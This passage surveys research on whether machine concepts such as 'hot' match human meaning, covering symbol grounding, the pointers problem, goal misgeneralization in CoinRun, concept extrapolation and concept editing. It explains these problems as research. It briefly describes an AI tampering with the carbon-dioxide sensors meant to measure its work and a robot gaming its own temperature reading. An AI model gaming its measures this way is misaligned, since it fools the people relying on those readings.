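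Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, can accept this account of pain, but they have no reason to require special circuits. If pain consists of those effects, a computer that simulates XCR-1 accurately enough and controls the same body also has pain. They would also say that if A feels anything when it touches a stove, so do B and the accidental robot C.

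Critics answer that a simulation of something often lacks its most important property. Müller objects to Steels's language-playing robots on these grounds, writing that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". Functionalists can reply that a simulated calculator really adds. They disagree over whether feeling is more like milk or more like addition, and we can't settle that with robots that behave identically. Müller sets the question aside. He recommends working on what he calls the easy problem, explaining and reproducing the role of meaning in behaviour, and leaving the hard problem, which involves conscious experience.

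A learned withdrawal is weaker evidence of feeling than it might seem. When people touch a hot stove, a reflex through the spinal cord starts to pull the hand away before they feel any pain. Someone whose spinal cord is completely severed may still have a withdrawal reflex in a leg they can't feel. In experiments, rats whose spinal cords had been cut off from their brains still learned to keep their legs bent when straightening them brought a shock, but few people would say that the lower spinal cord feels pain.

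A's withdrawal does show that its network has linked certain signals with damage and uses the link to protect the arm. The threshold robot's fixed rule also protects the arm, but it has not linked any signals with damage. B's withdrawal shows even less about its past, because B has never been burned but pulls away from the stove exactly as a robot with a year of burns would.

Besides withdrawal, researchers who study pain in animals check whether an animal will give up something it values to avoid the harm, whether it tends its wounds and whether painkillers change its behaviour. In one set of experiments, hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave if they liked that kind of shell less. Researchers could test a robot similarly by putting tools it needs on surfaces of different temperatures. But this evidence is weaker for robots, because a designer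 can program any of these behaviours directly, and a robot may use a language model trained on many descriptions of how people in pain behave.

Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, says that the argument over whether machines really understand is only about definitions, but that an ethical question remains. For A and B, one ethical question is whether the damage A learned from was bad for A. If there is a real chance that it was, engineers have a reason to let as few robots as possible learn about heat by being burned, and to give the others copies of what those robots learned.

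## Matching a machine's concepts to human meaning

Before engineers copy one robot's concept of heat into a thousand others, they need to check that it matches what people mean by "hot". In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a criterion they could use without first settling the disputes about origins and feelings. By his criterion, a variable inside an agent is a symbol for something in the world, within a given set of environments, if someone who knows the variable can predict that thing well there. For example, the learning robot's "hot" signal is a symbol for heat in a kitchen if someone who sees only the signal can tell which objects there are hot.

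One measure Armstrong suggests is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the objects in a kitchen are hot, and the robot's yes/no signal is wrong at random with probability p. The number of bits it carries about whether an object is hot is

information = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A signal that is never wrong carries 1 bit, which fully answers a yes/no question with even odds. A signal that is wrong 25% of the time carries only 1 − 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits, and one that is wrong half the time carries none. A signal that is always wrong also carries 1 bit, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse it. A robot that didn't reverse it would pick up every hot pan and avoid every cold one, so the number of bits doesn't show whether a robot uses its signal properly.

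### From the laboratory to a clever adversary

Armstrong's criterion includes a set of environments because arguments about understanding often depend on which cases people have in mind. For example, one person describes a case where a thermostat tracks the temperature, and a critic describes one where it doesn't. Armstrong thinks Searle's denial that thermostats have beliefs about temperature rests on this kind of difference.

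He compares a thermostat with a person who is trying hard to report the right temperature, and who can use thermometers, and with an ideal superintelligent robot that has the same aim:

| Environments | Thermostat | Person | Ideal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Everyday settings | Sometimes wrong | Accurate | Accurate |
| A rather stupid adversary interferes | Fails | Mostly accurate | Accurate |
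| A very intelligent adversary interferes | Fails | Fails | Accurate |
| Every possible environment | Fails | Fails | Fails in some |

The thermostat goes wrong in everyday settings, such as when someone leaves its thermometer in the sun or replaces the wire that connects it. Its variable still tracks the current in the wire, so Armstrong says it is better described as measuring current. A person would move the thermometer into the shade. Even a person fooled by the clever adversary might correct the mistake if someone explained the trick, but no information would help the thermostat. The ability to correct mistakes seems closer to what people mean by understanding than accuracy alone. The learning robot is somewhere between the thermostat and the person, because it can at least detect that its fingertip and its camera disagree.

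Armstrong also considers the feeling that it is hot here. People derived the idea of temperature from this feeling, but it is a poor guide to temperature almost everywhere, since a fever or a walk in from the cold can change it. A thermometer is also a poor guide to felt heat, as the contact temperatures of the spoon and the pan showed. An engineer who uses the criterion therefore has to decide first whether the robot's "hot" should predict temperature or felt heat.

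### Black cats and white dogs

Suppose someone trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs. They may think they have an animal classifier when they have a colour classifier. In the training pictures, the network's output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well, so by Armstrong's criterion it is a symbol for both. Armstrong thinks it makes no sense to ask which one the output really represents in those pictures, because the two words are synonyms there.

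Testing a classifier on a white cat or a black dog shows whether it sorts by colour or by kind of animal. If a test uses equal numbers of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs, the output of a pure colour classifier carries 1 bit about colour and none about the kind of animal. The robot that learned "hot" from a person in a red apron needs the same kind of test.

Readers objected in the comments that the criterion assumes what it should explain, because it starts with variables that someone has already picked out in the agent and in the world. One reader pointed out that people understand cups by using them well before they have a word for them. Armstrong acknowledged that he had taken the variables as given and left the problem of finding them for later. The objection succeeds if the criterion is supposed to explain how meaning begins, because whoever applies it must already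 have the concept of temperature. The objection is weaker if the criterion is a test for people who already know what they mean by "hot".

The criterion also counts too many things as symbols. A robot's battery voltage drops in the cold, so the voltage predicts temperature to some extent even if nothing in the robot uses it for that. Requiring the robot to use a variable because it predicts temperature would exclude the voltage, but that brings back the questions about purpose and history.

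In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong considers how one agent could use symbols that another agent wrote. If the symbols are grounded, a short translation is enough. For example, someone who finds the threshold robot's records might need only the sentence "G1 is the fingertip's temperature in Celsius". Random symbols would need a translation long enough to contain all the information about the world itself. Requiring a short translation therefore excludes most of the arbitrary matchings in Newman's argument, because pairing kettles with Tuesdays takes a list as long as the data. But a translation's length depends partly on which words are already available for writing it.

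### Goals without a thermometer

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend, which requires it to represent what they mean. A programmer could create a variable called "human welfare" and tell the system to maximize it. McDermott's renaming test would replace that name with G1, so only whatever sets the variable's value could connect it to welfare. A fingertip sensor sets the temperature variable, but there is no such sensor for welfare, so the programmer would have to substitute things a machine can count, such as smiles or survey answers.

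Even a good sensor may stop being a reliable guide once a system tries to control its reading. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine an AI that has to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, and does so by interfering with them. Similarly, a robot that had to keep its "temperature" variable below 60 could hold its fingertip in iced water even if the kitchen were on fire.

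A learned concept doesn't depend on a single sensor or definition, but it may follow the wrong feature. Franklin and colleagues describe a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting the chest drains doctors insert to treat them. It was therefore no use for patients who still needed a diagnosis.

The same thing can happen to a goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Varying the coin's position during training made this less common. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could cope with coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over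 only the last 20% of it. So training doesn't have to include every situation, as long as it separates the intended goal from the likely substitutes.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the difficulty has a more basic cause than badly chosen examples. *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the idea that people value latent variables, things they infer rather than observe directly. For example, a host doesn't want guests to be in pain, even if they hide it. The host may also care whether people they will never meet are happy, though they have no way to check.

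An AI might try to learn such values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. Suppose one world contains a genocide that few pictures show. People who don't notice it will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If they give low rankings only to worlds with mass graves in the news, the AI may learn that they prefer killings nobody reports. Asking people to rank the AI's actions doesn't solve this, because they would have to predict what the actions would cause. They might not understand some actions, just as someone in the Middle Ages wouldn't have understood genetic engineering.

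An AI may not be able to satisfy people's values just by working out the truth about the world, because some of the things people care about may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI will make bad predictions if it adopts this person's picture of the world, but a better picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "happy ghosts". The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's picture correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

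Caloric is easier to match to something real than ghosts are. An eighteenth-century chemist who wanted more caloric in the bedroom was wrong about what heat is, but lighting the fire would have given him what he wanted. An AI could work this out because energy does most of what the chemist thought caloric did, whereas nothing similar exists for ghosts. Many concepts that matter for alignment, such as freedom or a good life, probably fall between the two.

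Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Language models make part of the problem look easier, since they learned from text how people use words like "happy" and can apply them sensibly to new cases. But a system can describe a concept correctly without having it as its goal. Someone still has to connect the goal to the right internal state, and feedback from people may instead connect it to whatever makes them approve.

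### When a concept stops fitting the world

Some concepts work well until the world changes. Franklin and colleagues write that before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and occurred together with all the other signs of death. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and restart or replace it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who survived their operations. Franklin and colleagues call this change model splintering, where the features that made up a concept no longer occur together, so the old definition stops working. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

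In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong describes cases ranging from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in a whole theory of the world, where it may be unclear what to do. *Concept Extrapolation*, his collection of posts on the subject, gives the example of defining human beings in terms of quantum fields.

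"Hot" becomes ambiguous in the upper atmosphere, where the gas is often above 700 °C but so thin that it would hardly warm a hand. In kitchens, high temperature and the power to burn go together reasonably well, but this gas has only the high temperature. A robot that repairs satellites would have to know why someone was asking before it could say whether the gas was hot. Armstrong makes a similar point about tests of understanding, arguing that failing to apply a concept in an environment where it isn't clearly defined isn't a failure to understand it.

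Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method for extending a goal in this way in the game *CoinRun*. After training on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, their agent explored 50 new levels with coins in other places, without finding out what earned a reward. An algorithm called ACE then produced two possible goals, reaching the end and getting the coin, which both fitted the training but differed in the new levels. A person looked at one typical picture of success for each goal and chose the coin, and the agent practised that goal in the new levels. One version of the method skipped the person's choice and pursued the average of the two goals.

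| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% |

The agent with standard training did barely better than one that always moved right, and a single answer from a person helped much more. But the evidence is limited. The algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The test covered one simple game, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The ACE agents also practised in the new levels, but the standard agent did not.

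The method would suit the robot that can't tell "hot" from "near a red apron". The robot could look for a cold pan beside the apron and ask someone whether the pan is hot. But this works only if "hot" is one of the possibilities the algorithm generates.

### Concepts before values

Discussions of alignment usually focus on giving AI systems the right values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines must first share the concepts they use to describe the world. In their example, someone pours the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and young children believe the tall glass contains more. A child and an adult can both want fair shares and still disagree about what is fair, because the child doesn't have the adult's concept of volume.

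A mismatch in concepts can also make a machine misjudge what someone wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions, usually by assuming that they understand their situation and act sensibly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

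A robot could make the same mistake with a hot pan. Suppose it sees someone reach for a black pan at 200 °C. In a group of 100,000 people, 100 would touch a hot pan on purpose, and 1 in 10,000 of the rest would touch one by accident despite knowing it was hot. If the robot assumes that everyone knows the pan is hot, it expects 100 deliberate touches and about 10 accidents, so it calculates a 91% chance that the person wants to touch a hot pan. If it assumes instead that 10% of people don't know, and that half of them would pick up the pan, it expects about 5,000 more touches by people who don't realize it's hot. The chance that the person wants to touch a hot pan then falls to about 2%, so the robot should shout a warning.

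In symbols, the standard method estimates the reward R that best explains a person's actions ζ. Rane and colleagues also estimate the person's own picture of how the world works, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

They tested this on simulated people walking through grids to reach a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks stood in the way, and some had notches that people could walk through if they noticed them. In the hardest case, the simulated person preferred the pink goal but didn't know about notches, so they could reach it in only one of three grids. The standard method gave yellow as the preferred goal, with high confidence. The joint method correctly gave pink, as did 70% of the 100 people who watched the same routes. In the three other cases, 98% or 99% of people answered correctly.

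Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one. With only four cases, the difference between those correlations doesn't mean much. The hardest case is better evidence, although the researchers had specified exactly which misunderstanding the joint method should check for. People can misunderstand in far more ways in a real kitchen, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model wouldn't be enough there.

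A machine may not need to learn people's concepts before it learns their values. According to the theory behind the experiment, people simplify a situation in ways that suit their goals, so their values also shape their concepts. The successful method estimated both together. Its success supports the claim that a machine can't safely ignore people's concepts when it learns their values, but not the claim that it has to learn the concepts beforehand.

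### Training on human judgements

Training a model on people's judgements of similarity can improve its concepts. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for models that process images in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). These models are usually good at grouping things that look alike, such as breeds of dog, but worse at broader categories. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruit, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

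The training had three steps:

1. The researchers took a large vision model and adjusted its embeddings to predict which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out, and how uncertain they would be.
2. This adjusted model, the teacher, sorted a much larger collection of pictures into clusters. It then judged sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. Other vision models, the students, learned to give the same judgements as the teacher, with a penalty for changing too much of what they already knew.

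The teacher's judgements are probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a kettle and a radiator a similarity of 2, the kettle and a snowball 1, and the radiator and the snowball 0. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all three. This gives a 67% chance that the kettle and the radiator belong together, with 24% and 9% for the other pairs. A student that gives each pair 33% has to move the kettle and the radiator closer together. Learning from probabilities also teaches the student which choices people find difficult.

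To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Kind of judgement | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

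The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A model can score higher than this because it predicts the majority's choice, which is more stable than any one person's. The models improved most in the broad categories, where the worst model had hardly done better than guessing. After training, the models were also more uncertain about the comparisons that took people longer.

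Making the models' concepts more human also helped with other tasks. When the models had to classify pictures after seeing one example of each class, they improved in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their models ignore context, that people in different cultures may judge similarity differently, and that human judgements contain mistakes that a machine shouldn't copy. Context matters because a kettle is like a radiator when someone is judging what could burn them, but more like a teapot when they are setting the table. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the first of these limits.

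Nearly all the students' training also came from the teacher, so any mistake the teacher made about people could spread to every student. Pictures are little help with heat, so researchers could instead collect similarity judgements from people who touched the objects, then train a robot to match those judgements using its touch signals. That would probably bring the robot's concept of heat closer to what people feel, but it could make the robot worse at measuring temperature.

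### Changing a concept inside a model

Researchers can also try to find a concept inside a trained model and change it directly. In the network with units A and B, heat was half the sum of the two and harm was half their difference. The cold, safe metal had the values (−2, 0). Adding the heat direction, (2, 2), gives (0, 2), the pattern for the warm radiator. The network now represents something hot but still safe, as intended.

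If the researchers had left the radiator out of their examples, they would have found the direction (3, 1) instead. Adding that to the cold metal gives (1, 1). Heat rises from −1 to +1 as before, but harm also rises, from −1 to 0, so the network no longer represents the object as safe. If the researchers checked only whether the network's output was now "hot", they would think the edit had worked perfectly.

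Real models have this problem even when researchers know which concepts to look for. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split a model's activity into separate features. Each concept was spread over many features, and each feature typically responded to only one concept. But increasing or decreasing one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions. Adjusting a feature that responds only to heat may therefore change more than the model's handling of heat, because later parts of the model may also use that feature for other things. Anyone who edits a robot's concept of "too hot to touch" should also test whether the edit has changed how it handles other things, such as knives and ice.

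People also need a name for what they are editing, and some of a model's concepts may not match any human word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* proposes inventing new words for such concepts, which people and models could then use in ordinary sentences. If a robot had learned a concept for pans that are safe for its gripper but dangerous for skin, a new word might be more useful than forcing the concept to match "hot". However, people would have to learn the word from examples, and they could misunderstand it just as the linguist could misunderstand "gavagai".

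### Whether good learners converge

Matching a machine's concepts to human meaning would be easier if any system that learned enough about the world ended up with roughly human concepts. The argument for expecting this is that the world has regularities useful to almost any learner. Wentworth says even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise that trees form a pattern, because examining one tree reveals a lot about others.

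*Natural Latents* (2025) makes the argument mathematical. Suppose two thermometers are in the same pot of soup. The soup's temperature is a natural latent, meaning a variable that meets two conditions. Once someone knows the temperature, one thermometer's reading doesn't help them predict the other's. And either thermometer alone is enough to work out the temperature, at least approximately. If two learners make the same predictions about the thermometers, and one of them uses a natural latent, that learner can be sure its variable can be translated into the other's terms. The paper proves that the conditions are both sufficient and necessary for this guarantee. The learners still have to find out which of their words refer to which natural latents.

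Temperature is a favourable example, but felt heat is less so because it depends on the human body. A robot with a metal gripper could predict everything that happens to pans without a variable for felt heat, and would need one only to predict people. The concept of a chair may be similar, since office chairs and stools have little in common except that a person can sit on them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the literature on natural latents for having too few worked examples and being vague about how the mathematics applies to different kinds of concept.

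Experiments give some support for convergence. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which a program had to match two new words with two new pictures, using only how each resembled known words and pictures. The program was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts, and about 90% of the time with 83. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another study, the similarities among human brain responses to 92 pictures partly matched those among recordings from macaques, which don't have words for any of the objects. But people and macaques share most of their evolutionary history and have similar eyes, so this is weak evidence about machines.

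Other results count against convergence, or at least against the idea that better performance produces it. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Larger models classified the photographs more accurately, but their similarity judgements weren't consistently closer to people's. The task a model was trained on affected this match more than its size did. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the models, but those related to sport or royalty matched people's less well.

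Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise found that models with different training objectives had quite different similarity structures. These became much more alike after the models were trained further on the same human judgements, so the agreement came from the extra training. Steels and Belpaeme had found something comparable in simulated agents, whose colour categories became alike only when the agents communicated with each other.

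Machines and humans therefore seem most likely to converge on concepts that help any learner predict the world, and less likely to converge on those that depend on human bodies or customs. A good learner will probably form a concept of temperature without anyone's help, but it will form a concept of "too hot for a child to hold" only if its training gives it a reason to predict what happens to children or what people say about them.
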